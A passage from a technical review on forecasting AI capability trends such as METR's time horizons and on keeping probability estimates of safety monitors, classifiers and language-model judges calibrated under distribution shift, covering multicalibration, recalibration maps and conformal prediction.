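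The three doubling times predict 7, 8 and 10 hours over those two and a half months. The estimate of 12 hours is closest to the 10 predicted from the shortest window. But the estimate's 95% confidence interval (5.3 to 66 hours) contains all three predictions, so we can't tell from this one model which window was right.

### The measurement behind the trend

The interval is so wide because a time horizon is itself the output of a regressor. For each AI system, METR fits a logistic curve to its success rates,

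$$p=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a human needs for the task, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In *Impact of Modelling Assumptions on Time Horizon Results*, METR (2026) explains that until March the fit included a ridge penalty on $\beta$ that should not have been there. The penalty made all the curves too shallow, and removing it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

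This correction hardly affects the trend. A 20% cut removes about a third of a doubling, and the 88.6-day trend implies about eight doublings over 2024 and 2025. Even if the full cut applied to the newest model and none of it to the oldest, the doubling time would lengthen only to about 92 days.

The estimate for an individual model is much more fragile, because METR has few tasks long enough that the best systems fail them. No task is longer than 30 hours, and only 31 take eight hours or more. METR timed humans on just five of those, and the lengths of the rest are estimates. For Opus 4.6, the fitted curve crosses 80% success at about 70 minutes, where there are plenty of tasks. The 50% horizon is $4^{1/\beta}$ times as long, which is about 12 hours if the slope $\beta$ is 0.6 and about 8.5 hours if it is 0.7.

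Easy tasks can therefore change the estimate for hard ones. A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower, which moves its 50% point to a longer task length. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its scores had only improved.

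METR also tried about ten other curves. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI system best predicted results on held-out groups of related tasks, and it puts Opus 4.6 at a little over 8 hours. Estimating a separate slope for each system increases variance more than it reduces bias. But the held-out groups cover the same range of lengths as the rest of the suite, so this test gives little evidence about tasks longer than any in the data, just as random cross-validation on data collected over time gives little evidence about the future.

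Errors in the task lengths probably also inflate the top of the scale. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. Many of the longest recorded lengths are likely to be overestimates. METR gauged the effect by adding more noise to the lengths, measuring how much the horizons rose, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The result suggests that removing the noise would reduce Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40% under the current model, though METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

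The choice of tasks matters most. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated horizon fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 minutes for the 1106 version of GPT-4 and rose from 138 minutes to 214 minutes for GPT-5. The estimated growth between the two systems therefore rose from 4.0 doublings to 5.9, although neither system had changed. For Opus 4.6, leaving out the publicly available tasks lowers the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removes a handful of machine-learning optimization tasks on which the model did very well.

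Human time may also be an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty for AI, using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line in log time elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's windows starting in 2023 and 2024 begin with systems in the flat stretch, where steady progress makes the horizon grow unusually fast. This may account for part of the apparent acceleration, in which case the shortest window gives too steep a forecast.

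Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. All the one-year forecasts in the table above exceed that limit. METR responded in November with Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Progress was weaker where success requires judgment, and METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

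The same article gives the doubling time in METR's original plot as four months, but METR reported seven. Four months is close to the later estimate for data since 2023. The estimate depends on the period the data cover, so a doubling time means little unless that period is stated.

### Lines, curves and breaks

METR chose an exponential trend because it fitted the data for models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear trend or a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It rejected a logistic trend, which levels off, because the data showed no slowdown. But a logistic curve at 1% of its ceiling is only 1% below the exponential curve with the same early growth, and METR's horizon estimates are uncertain by far more than that. The data therefore can't distinguish a ceiling a hundred times the present level from no ceiling.

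METR's comparison used the same models for fitting and for judging the fit. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) instead tested forecasts on later models. They divided 38 language models into four groups by release date and used an expanding window, predicting each later group's performance on six benchmarks from all the groups before it. They counted errors only for frontier models, defined as those that outperformed every earlier model.

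Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways to forecast benchmark scores. The direct ones fit an S-shaped logistic curve from release date, or from the amount of computation used in training, to the benchmark score. The others first predict a general measure of ability with a straight line, then convert it to a benchmark score with a logistic curve. That measure is either the models' Elo rating, which comes from users' votes between pairs of answers, or PC-1, the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. The researchers recomputed PC-1 at each origin from the data available by then, leaving out the benchmark they were predicting. The table gives the root-mean-square error, on a scale where a perfect benchmark score is 1.

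| Route | From release date | From computation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Through Elo | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.082 | 0.105 |

All the routes from release date have the same shape, because a straight line followed by a logistic curve is another logistic curve in the date. The indirect routes differ in how they estimate its parameters. They use frontier models to fit ability against date, and all available models to fit benchmark scores against ability. The extra data probably lower the variance, so this result supports pooling information more than it supports straight lines or any other particular curve. The result is also noisy, because each test period contained few frontier models.

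Recent progress at Anthropic is harder to predict with a straight line. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main results of METR's 11-week investigation of the company's internal research. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A line fitted to the earlier data would have missed nearly half of the following year's progress.

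The forecast from there depends on whether the change was a single jump or a lasting change of slope. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone fit a jump followed by the old rate of growth, but that this reading fails once METR's data on unreleased models are included. Outside forecasters usually see only the public models. After one year at 1.9 times the old rate, scores are 0.9 years of old growth above the old line. If that was a jump, they will still be 0.9 years ahead after another year, but if the slope changed for good, they will be 1.8 years ahead.

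A trend that is correct for one kind of work can be a poor forecast for another. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI systems can complete. Part of this argument uses data from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). From March to October, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on internal research tasks that take humans two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

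As a rough comparison, METR's logistic formula, drawn through the midpoints of the two categories, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, or one doubling every five months. That rate is within the range of METR's doubling times, but the horizons are far below the 12 hours that METR estimated for Opus 4.6 in February. At five months per doubling, the gap between 50 minutes and 12 hours equals about a year and a half of growth. The same calculation gives an 80% horizon of 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October. This is weaker evidence because both figures are far below the two-hour minimum in these data, but it agrees with Naam's observation that the 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than METR's trend predicts. Forecasters who use METR's growth rate may therefore do reasonably well at 50% success but badly at 80%.

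### Drift without a trend

When time only gives the order of the data, an evaluator can keep using the latest regressor, refit it regularly, or try to anticipate the drift. Madaan and colleagues tested ways to anticipate it. They trained language models on successive months of news. They also trained image and text classifiers on successive periods of four other datasets, including yearbook portraits and satellite photographs. At each stage, they used the parameters learned so far to construct parameters for the future, without access to future data.

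Drift noticeably hurt performance on these datasets. A summarization model trained once, in January 2012, ended up with about 30% higher perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) than one updated every month. But no method consistently did better than simply using the latest parameters. Averaging past parameters usually made predictions worse. Shrinking the latest parameters towards zero helped on the news tasks but hurt on the other datasets.

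Extrapolating the parameters did worse than leaving them alone. The method takes the latest parameters $\theta_t$ and adds a multiple of their most recent change:

$$\tilde\theta=\theta_t+\alpha(\theta_t-\theta_{t-1})$$

Even when Madaan and colleagues used future data to find the best $\alpha$, it was often below 1 and sometimes negative. To see how this can happen, suppose the true value of a single parameter takes random steps of variance $\tau^2$, and each estimate of it has an independent error of variance $v$. The last step then doesn't help predict the next one, but averaging in the previous estimate reduces the error in the latest. The best choice is $\alpha=-v/(2v+\tau^2)$, which is always negative. With $\alpha=1$, estimation error alone contributes a variance of $5v$, compared with $v$ for the latest estimate. Extrapolation helps only if the drift has a persistent component that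 is large compared with this noise.

The same model gives a rule for how much recent data to use when refitting. If an evaluator estimates a drifting rate by averaging the last $L$ months, sampling noise contributes a variance of $v/L$ and drift contributes roughly $\tau^2L/3$, so the best window is about $\sqrt{3v}/\tau$ months. If the noise in one month's estimate has twelve times the variance of a month's real movement, the best window is about six months. Forecasters of rare misbehaviour must also choose how much past traffic to include, and they face the same tradeoff.

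Withholding recent data for validation can also make a model less accurate on later data. *TabReD* (Rubachev et al., 2025), a benchmark of timestamped industrial tables, reserves the last part of the period before deployment for choosing between models and tests them on still later data. In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, Cai and Ye (2025) found that neural networks did better on the test data when the earlier data was split at random into training and validation sets. Methods that predict from similar past cases, which had done badly in TabReD's original comparison, improved most.

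Cai and Ye judged every model on later data, so their result doesn't support using random splits to estimate future error. They attributed the gain from random splits mainly to two differences. A random split lets the model learn from the most recent cases, which most resemble the test data. It also makes the validation cases more like the training cases, so the choice between models is less biased. When they kept the validation and test sets the same, moving the training data closer to the test period improved the results. Random splits were unstable, however, and Cai and Ye designed a split by date that did about as well with less variation. An evaluator can use both findings by estimating the error with rolling origins, then refitting the model on all data up to the present before release.

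In *Calibration Drift in Regression and Machine Learning Models for Acute Kidney Injury* (2017), Davis and colleagues fitted seven models to predict which hospital patients would develop a kidney injury during their stay. They used admissions to American veterans' hospitals in 2003, then tested the models on the following nine years. All seven kept their ability to rank patients by risk, but they came to overestimate that risk. A hospital that tracked only the AUC, which measures ranking, would have missed the problem.

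The overestimates grew over time for logistic regression and its penalized variants, but stayed small and stable for the random forest and the neural network. This is evidence against generally preferring simple models under drift. Kidney injuries had become less common, which pushed every model towards overestimation. The relation between the patients' characteristics and their risk had also changed, which affected the models differently. Most of the later patients probably still resembled earlier ones, so the flexible models rarely had to extrapolate and could benefit from fitting the original relation more closely. A forecast of next year's AI systems always requires extrapolation, because its date is later than any in the training data.

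## Keeping probabilities calibrated when the data change

The kidney-injury models still ranked patients well after nine years, but their predicted probabilities had become too high. This can happen even if the risk for each type of case has not changed.

Suppose a monitor assigns a 0.3 probability of harm to conversations from two groups. The true rate of harm among these conversations is 0.1 in group A and 0.5 in group B. If the source data contain equal numbers from both groups, the overall rate is 0.3 and the score is calibrated. If the target data contain 10% from A and 90% from B, the overall rate is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.46, and the score is far too low. This is pure covariate shift, because neither group's rate has changed.

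In general, the frequency of the outcome at score $q$ is the average of the true probabilities $f(x)$ over the target inputs with that score:

$$P_t(y=1\mid q)=E_t[f(x)\mid q(x)=q]$$

A regressor is calibrated on the source data if, among inputs that receive the same prediction, the average true probability equals that prediction. Changing the mix of these inputs can change the average unless they all have the same true probability. A regressor therefore stays calibrated under every possible covariate shift only if it outputs the correct probability for each input, which is a much stronger requirement than calibration on the source.

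Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, showed the effect on artificial data. They fitted a small neural network that learned the true probabilities imperfectly, then corrected its outputs using held-out source data. Among cases with a corrected probability between 0.7 and 0.8, 70–80% were positive in the source data, as calibration requires, but nearly all were positive in the target data. The corrected probabilities were less well calibrated on the target data than the uncorrected ones.

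### Calibration within many groups

*Multicalibration* requires a regressor to be calibrated within each of many groups, which may overlap. In the example, the regressor would have to output 0.1 for group A and 0.5 for group B, and these probabilities are right for any mix of the two. If the groups don't overlap, a shift that changes only their sizes can't break the calibration.

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, measure the calibration error within a group $g$ by

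$$K(g)=\sum_v P(q=v\mid g)\,\big(v-P(y=1\mid q=v,g)\big)^2$$

and call a regressor approximately multicalibrated if $K(g)\le\alpha/P(g)$ for every group. The division by $P(g)$ makes the requirement looser for rare groups. With $\alpha=0.001$, the typical error can be at most 0.04 in a group that makes up half the data, but it can reach 0.32 in a group that makes up 1%. If that rare group becomes common in the target, the original guarantee is of little use.

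A simple algorithm achieves multicalibration by correcting scores repeatedly. For every combination of a group $g$ and a score $v$, it computes $P(q=v,g)(v-u)^2$, where $u$ is the observed frequency of the outcome in that combination. It then changes the score to $u$ in the combination where this quantity is largest, and repeats until every group meets the requirement. Each correction lowers the Brier score by exactly this quantity. In the example, correcting group A lowers the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.19, and correcting group B then lowers it to 0.17.

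The evaluator has to choose the groups. Fedorova and colleagues predicted whether answers by the language model Qwen3-8B were correct. To get a starting score, they asked Qwen3-8B whether its own answer was true or false and compared the probabilities it assigned to the two words. They formed topic groups by clustering similar questions. They formed other groups by having another language model answer ten yes-or-no questions about the reasoning Qwen3-8B wrote before answering, such as whether the reasoning expressed uncertainty.

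Calibration within topics left large errors that cancelled out, as in the two-group example. For 87 held-out computer-security answers, the topic-calibrated confidence was between 70% and 80% and averaged 76.1%, close to the actual accuracy of 74.7%. But for 34 of them, the reasoning had presented several answers as plausible. Only 50% of these 34 were correct, compared with 90.6% of the other 53. Adding the reasoning groups to the topic groups lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% on the four benchmarks.

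Fedorova and colleagues then fitted the corrections on one benchmark and applied them unchanged to another, for all twelve ordered pairs of benchmarks. The table gives Brier scores when both kinds of group are used. The last column gives the score from always predicting Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the target benchmark.

| Used on (accuracy) | Uncorrected | Fitted on MMLU | Fitted on MMLU-Pro | Fitted on TriviaQA | Fitted on PopQA | Constant |
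|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (83%) | 0.233 | 0.112 | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.269 | 0.139 |
| MMLU-Pro (75%) | 0.359 | 0.147 | 0.139 | 0.168 | 0.337 | 0.186 |
| TriviaQA (62%) | 0.294 | 0.190 | 0.176 | 0.163 | 0.212 | 0.236 |
| PopQA (21%) | 0.382 | 0.259 | 0.204 | 0.169 | 0.109 | 0.166 |

The transferred corrections, which combined topic and reasoning groups, improved on the uncorrected scores in eleven of the twelve directions and on corrections for topic groups alone in all twelve. Corrections for reasoning groups alone did better than the combination in eleven. Fedorova and colleagues suggest that topics found in one benchmark may describe another poorly, whereas a question such as "does the reasoning express uncertainty?" means the same in every benchmark.

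The uncorrected scores are a weak baseline, though. The constant prediction beats the transferred corrections in five directions, all to or from PopQA, where accuracy was far lower than on the other benchmarks. Evidently, answers with the same starting score and the same kind of reasoning can be right much more often on one benchmark than on another. Multicalibration protects against changes in the sizes of the chosen groups, but not against changes in accuracy within them.

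The benefit of reasoning groups also depends on the task. When Fedorova and colleagues predicted whether a chatbot's response was unsafe, reasoning groups alone did worse than topic groups, with a Brier score of 0.118 against 0.107. Using both gave 0.106, and adding five questions about safety reasoning lowered it to 0.102. They did not test whether these corrections transfer to other safety data.

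### How many parameters to fit

An evaluator who can't refit the regressor can still apply a *recalibration map*, a function fitted afterwards that turns its scores into better probabilities. The common maps differ mainly in how many parameters they have. Writing $\mathrm{logit}(s)=\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$ for the log odds of a score $s$:

| Map | Parameters | Log odds after recalibration |
|---|---|---|
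| Temperature scaling | 1 | $\mathrm{logit}(s)/T$ |
| Platt scaling | 2 | $a\,\mathrm{logit}(s)+b$ |
| Beta calibration | 3 | $a\ln s-b\ln(1-s)+c$ |
| Isotonic regression | Grows with the data | Any non-decreasing step function |

A temperature of 2 turns 0.9 into 0.75 and 0.1 into 0.25, and leaves 0.5 unchanged. Temperature scaling can therefore correct general overconfidence or underconfidence, but it can't move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other. It works badly for monitors of rare harms, because a temperature of 2 also turns 0.01 into 0.09. Platt scaling adds the constant $b$, which multiplies all the odds by $e^b$ and so can correct scores that are consistently too high or too low. Beta calibration can stretch scores near 0 and scores near 1 by different amounts. Isotonic regression sorts the cases by score and merges neighbouring cases wherever the observed frequency would otherwise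 fall as the score rises.

When only a few target labels are available, a biased map with few parameters can be more accurate than a flexible one. Suppose an evaluator has 50 labels, five in each of ten bins centred on 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95. The simplest flexible map replaces each score with the observed frequency in its bin. That frequency has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/5}$, which reaches 0.22 at $p=0.5$. The variance averaged over the bins is 0.034, which gives a typical error of 0.18.

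Temperature scaling uses all 50 labels to estimate one number. If the original scores are roughly right, the standard formula for logistic regression gives a typical standard error of about 0.05 for temperature scaling and 0.08 for Platt scaling. Temperature scaling therefore has the lower expected squared error as long as its bias is typically below about 0.18. With 5,000 labels, all the variances are a hundred times smaller, so the bias has to stay below about 0.018. The best map depends on both the number of labels and the shape of the miscalibration.

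### Correcting for a new base rate

Under label shift, the evaluator may not need any labelled target cases. If the base rate changes from $\pi_s$ in the source to $\pi_t$ in the target, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{q_t}{1-q_t}=\frac{q_s}{1-q_s}\cdot\frac{\pi_t/(1-\pi_t)}{\pi_s/(1-\pi_s)}$$

where $q_s$ is the calibrated source probability and $q_t$ the corrected one. Suppose the share of attacks rises from 5% to 20%. The prior odds go from 1/19 to 1/4, so all the odds are 4.75 times as high. A calibrated probability of 0.20 has odds of 0.25, which become 1.19, and the corrected probability is 0.54. This is Platt scaling with $a=1$ and $b=\ln 4.75$.

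If the new base rate is unknown, the evaluator can estimate it from unlabelled target scores. They start with the old rate, correct all the probabilities, take their average as the new rate, and repeat until the rate stops changing. Afrin and Shihab credit this procedure to Saerens and colleagues (2002).

The label-shift correction assumes that attacks and innocent requests each look the same as before. Suppose the original attacks still make up 5% of conversations, and the increase comes entirely from a new kind of attack, which makes up 15% and always scores below 0.1. Innocent conversations fall from 95% to 80%. Conversations scoring 0.20 are still all either old attacks or innocent requests, so their odds of being attacks rise only by a factor of 95/80. Their true probability is 0.23, but the correction gives 0.54. It also gives the new attacks probabilities that are too low, raising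 a score of 0.01 to only 0.05.

### Weighting the recalibration data

Under covariate shift, an evaluator with unlabelled target inputs can fit the recalibration map using importance weights. In the two-group example, group A falls from half of the data to a tenth and gets a weight of 0.2, while group B rises from half to nine tenths and gets a weight of 1.8. The weighted frequency of harm among source conversations scoring 0.3 is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.46, the correct frequency for the target.

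The map still gives both groups the same probability. It corrects the average for one mix, so the evaluator has to refit it when the mix changes again. A multicalibrated regressor would not need refitting, but its designer must know in advance which groups matter.

Pampari and Ermon applied weighted temperature scaling to a network that learned to recognize handwritten digits from one collection and was 70% accurate on another. Ordinary temperature scaling on the source collection left the network poorly calibrated on the target collection, while the weighted version calibrated it nearly as well as using labelled target data. They estimated the weights from features the network had learned to make similar in both collections, because weights based on raw images would have varied too much. Like dropping features before weighting, this reduces the weights' variance but can hide a difference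 that affects the outcome.

### Recalibrating language-model judges

Before language models were used as judges, Ovadia and colleagues found in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) that deep neural networks lose calibration when the test data come from a different domain than the training data. In an audit published in September 2026, Afrin and Shihab test whether recalibration maps for language-model judges carry over from one kind of task to another.

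A small language model answered 40 questions in each of eight domains, including mathematics, programming, summarization and reading comprehension. Each judge received the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and gave the probability that the model's answer was correct. Afrin and Shihab fitted each map on 24 questions from one domain and tested it on 24 from another. Their main experiment used eight judges with up to 7 billion parameters and 56 ordered pairs of domains, for a total of 448 transfers.

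They also tried recalibrating with labels from the target domain, using 16 questions for fitting and different ones for testing. The table shows how much recalibration changed the average Brier score, which was 0.414 without it, and the share of transfers in which the score got worse.

| Map | Data used for fitting | Change in Brier score | Made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | One source domain | −0.147 | 13% |
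| Temperature | All seven other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt | One source domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Beta | One source domain | −0.046 | 34% |
| Isotonic | One source domain | −0.078 | 33% |
| Weighted Platt | One source domain, target questions | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt with label-shift correction | One source domain, target scores | +0.023 | 49% |
| Temperature | 16 target labels | −0.171 | 9% |
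| Platt | 16 target labels | −0.136 | 12% |

Temperature scaling transferred much better than the more flexible maps, and 16 labels from the target domain gave better results than 24 from another domain. But even the best average Brier score in the table, 0.243, is hardly better than the 0.25 a judge would get by always answering 0.5. Temperature scaling moves every probability towards 0.5 as $T$ grows, so much of its gain may come from pushing overconfident judges' answers close to 0.5 rather than from making them informative.

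This also suggests why Platt scaling transferred worse. When its slope $a$ is close to zero, it gives every answer a probability close to the source accuracy, and about a fifth of the source fits had collapsed in this way. Suppose accuracy is 90% in the source and 30% in the target. Assigning 0.9 to every answer then gives a Brier score of 0.57 on the target, compared with 0.25 for assigning 0.5. How much harm a failed map does depends on the probability it falls back to, as it did for the flexible models that revert to a constant far from their data.

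Further experiments used different judges and answers. Before recalibration, four newer judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters had a Brier score of 0.299, better than the earlier judges. Platt scaling fitted on another domain worsened their score by 0.018 on average, but fitting it on 16 labels from the target domain improved it by 0.118. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a score of 0.232 before recalibration. Platt scaling fitted on another domain worsened that score by 0.052, while fitting it on 16 target labels improved it by 0.052 and made no transfer worse. When a different small model wrote the answers, temperature scaling with 16 target labels was again the best method, and the label-shift correction again made results worse.

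Importance weighting had no effect because the domains barely overlapped. A classifier trained to tell source questions from target questions typically had an AUC of 1.0. After Afrin and Shihab clipped and normalized the weights, all source questions counted almost equally, so the effective sample size was typically 23.9 out of 24 even though the source data lacked cases comparable to the target questions.

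Afrin and Shihab also tested their implementation on artificial shifts made from the judges' records. Under a covariate shift that Platt scaling couldn't absorb, weighting lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256. Under label shift, the label-shift correction lowered it from 0.233 to 0.214, and to 0.173 when they supplied the true base rates. No method helped when they reversed the relation between score and correctness. The corrections therefore work when their assumptions hold, but changes between real domains didn't satisfy those assumptions.

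The difference in accuracy between the two domains was a poor predictor of whether a map would transfer. Its correlation with the change in Brier score under Platt scaling was 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55), and 0.09 for the second set of answers. Afrin and Shihab also prove that the accuracy gap can't be sufficient to predict transfer. Suppose half the answers score 0.25 and half score 0.75, and the scores are calibrated in the source. In one target the scores remain calibrated, and in another the true rates are swapped, so answers that score 0.25 are correct 75% of the time and vice versa. Accuracy is 50% in all three domains, so the gap is zero for both targets, but the calibration error is zero in the first target and 0.5 in the second.

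Without further assumptions, unlabelled target data can't guarantee calibration under distribution shift. For example, if the target data consist of many copies of a single input, the true rate of positive labels could be 0.25 or 0.75. The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, so any recalibration procedure that relies on them alone outputs the same probability and errs by at least 0.25 in one case.

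Afrin and Shihab also derived a statistical test that rejects a map when its calibration error is demonstrably too high. With 16 labels from each domain it rejected no maps, and with 1,024 it rejected only 13% of the bad ones. An evaluator with a few target labels would do better to use them to fit a simple map. The operator also has to set the decision thresholds again after applying a map. When Afrin and Shihab applied a Platt map from other domains and kept a threshold of 0.5, the share of answers the judges accepted fell from 74% to 37%.

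The results have wide uncertainty because all 448 transfers reuse the same eight judges and eight domains. The reference labels were also unreliable in two domains, where a small language model decided the borderline cases. The correlation with the accuracy gap was similar when Afrin and Shihab excluded those domains.

### Prediction sets with a guaranteed error rate

*Conformal prediction* uses a model's probabilities, without correcting them, to produce a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Developers can use the same idea to set thresholds for safety classifiers.

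The evaluator gives each of $n$ labelled calibration cases a score $V_i$ for how badly the model's prediction fits the true answer. A common choice is 1 minus the probability the model gave that answer. For a permitted error rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where $k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. The prediction set for a new case contains every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

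The guarantee relies on *exchangeability*, which means every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. With 99 calibration cases and $\alpha=0.1$, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If there are no ties, the new case's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the scores, so it is at or below the threshold with probability 90%. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are miscalibrated, but a poor model produces larger sets.

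The 90% coverage is an average over all cases. If half the questions are easy and half are hard, it could come from 99% coverage on the easy ones and 81% on the hard ones. If 90% of the target questions are hard, coverage falls to 82.8%, for the same reason that the score of 0.3 failed in the two-group example.

Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, cite Tibshirani and colleagues (2019) for conformal prediction under covariate shift. This version uses importance weights. Its threshold is the smallest $q$ for which

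$$\frac{\sum_i w(x_i)\,\mathbf 1\{V_i\le q\}}{\sum_i w(x_i)+w(x_{\text{new}})}\ge 1-\alpha$$

where $\mathbf 1\{V_i\le q\}$ is 1 if the score is at most $q$ and 0 otherwise. The weight of the new case appears in the denominator because its own score is unknown. Suppose the 99 calibration cases all have weight 1 and the new case has weight 20. The left side can't exceed 99/119, or 83%, so no finite threshold qualifies and the set contains every possible answer. The method thus becomes uninformative on very unfamiliar inputs instead of giving confident errors. This requires correct weights and an unchanged relation between inputs and outcomes.

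The online version drops both requirements but needs the true outcome after every prediction. Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced it in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. It adjusts the permitted error rate after each case:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-e_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a small step size. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.01$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009, which enlarges later sets, and a hit raises it by 0.001. These changes balance when one case in ten is a miss.

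Adding up the updates over $T$ cases shows that the average error rate differs from $\alpha$ by exactly $|\alpha_{T+1}-\alpha_1|/(\gamma T)$. Since $\alpha_t$ can't go beyond 0 or 1 by more than $\gamma$, this difference is at most 0.0091 after 10,000 cases if $\alpha_1=0.1$. The result requires no assumption about the data, so it holds even if users try to cause errors. But it covers only the long-run average, and many misses can still occur close together. A monitor's operator also rarely learns whether each conversation was harmful. If staff review only flagged conversations, the operator never learns of the attacks the monitor missed and can't compute $e_t$ for them.

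### Changed settings, prompts and questions

The guarantee can fail even when the distribution of questions stays the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight small language models on four benchmarks under twelve settings. The settings combined three levels of *quantization* (storing a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory) with four temperatures for computing the probabilities of the possible answers.

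They then fixed the deployment setting at 4-bit quantization, the strongest, and a temperature of 0.5, with a target coverage of 90%. The table compares calibration under this setting with calibration under the other eleven settings, averaged over the models.

| Benchmark | Same setting | Average of other settings | Worst other setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
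| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On the fourth benchmark, MobileActions, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target. Most of the coverage loss on MMLU-Pro seems to come from temperature, because averaging over the three quantization levels at a temperature of 0.5 gave almost the same figures.

A low temperature shrinks the prediction sets by making the probabilities more extreme. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the conformal threshold admits any answer with a probability of at least 0.25, so the set contains two answers. Halving the temperature changes the probabilities to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, which leaves only one answer in the set. If the original probabilities were correct, coverage for such questions falls from 80% to 50%.

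The effect also varied widely between models. On DBpedia-14 with 4-bit quantization, the worst mismatch left one model with 89% coverage and another with 22%, averaged over deployment temperatures. Calibrating under every setting and using the most cautious threshold restored the target coverage in nearly all cases, but produced larger sets. Pooling data from all the settings did not restore it, and gave only 68.6% coverage on MMLU-Pro. A developer who knows the deployment setting can calibrate under that setting instead.

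Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested *conformal risk control* under changes in the prompt. In their version, the model answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, chosen to keep the error rate among its answers at or below 10%. The model was Qwen3-4B, and it answered school science questions.

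With the original prompt, 7.3% of the answers were wrong. A more formal wording barely changed the error rate, to 7.8%. A prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 20.3%, twice the budget, even though the model answered fewer questions. Salem and colleagues attribute this to more diffuse probabilities. That explains why fewer answers passed the threshold, but the higher error rate suggests that the same level of confidence had also become less reliable. A new threshold calibrated on the reasoning prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7% but also reduced the share of questions answered from 67% to 36%. These results show that changing the prompt can break the guarantee, but they cover only one model and three prompts, too few to estimate how often this happens.

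They also changed the mix of questions. The calibration data had equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, while half of the test questions were hard. Qwen3-4B then exceeded the error budget in 47% of trials, compared with 11% without a shift. Its average error rate was 9.9%, so many of these violations must have been small. Separate thresholds for each level of difficulty eliminated the violations but made the model more cautious, lowering its average error rate to 3.4%. Salem and colleagues later compared their hierarchical method, which also sets thresholds by group, with a single threshold at which the model answered the same share of questions. The single threshold controlled the errors within each group about equally well, so most of the benefit came from answering fewer questions.

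Recalibrating on target data requires a minimum number of labels. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 10%, a developer needs at least 29 answered questions, even if all the answers are correct, because $0.9^{28}$ is above 0.05. Salem and colleagues tested this by moving Llama-3.1-8B from MMLU-Pro to the science questions. With 25 target labels, no threshold qualified, so the model answered nothing. It answered 28% of questions with 50 labels, 56% with 100, and 70% with 500, which matches its rate without a shift.

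Adding the old MMLU-Pro data to the 500 target labels lowered the share of questions the model answered to 42%. The old questions were much harder, so including them made the threshold too strict. But with only 25 target labels, the pooled data let the model answer 33% of questions, while the target labels alone let it answer none. The old data help when target labels are very scarce, but developers should drop the old data once they have enough new labels to set a threshold.

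## Predicting AI performance on new tasks and new models

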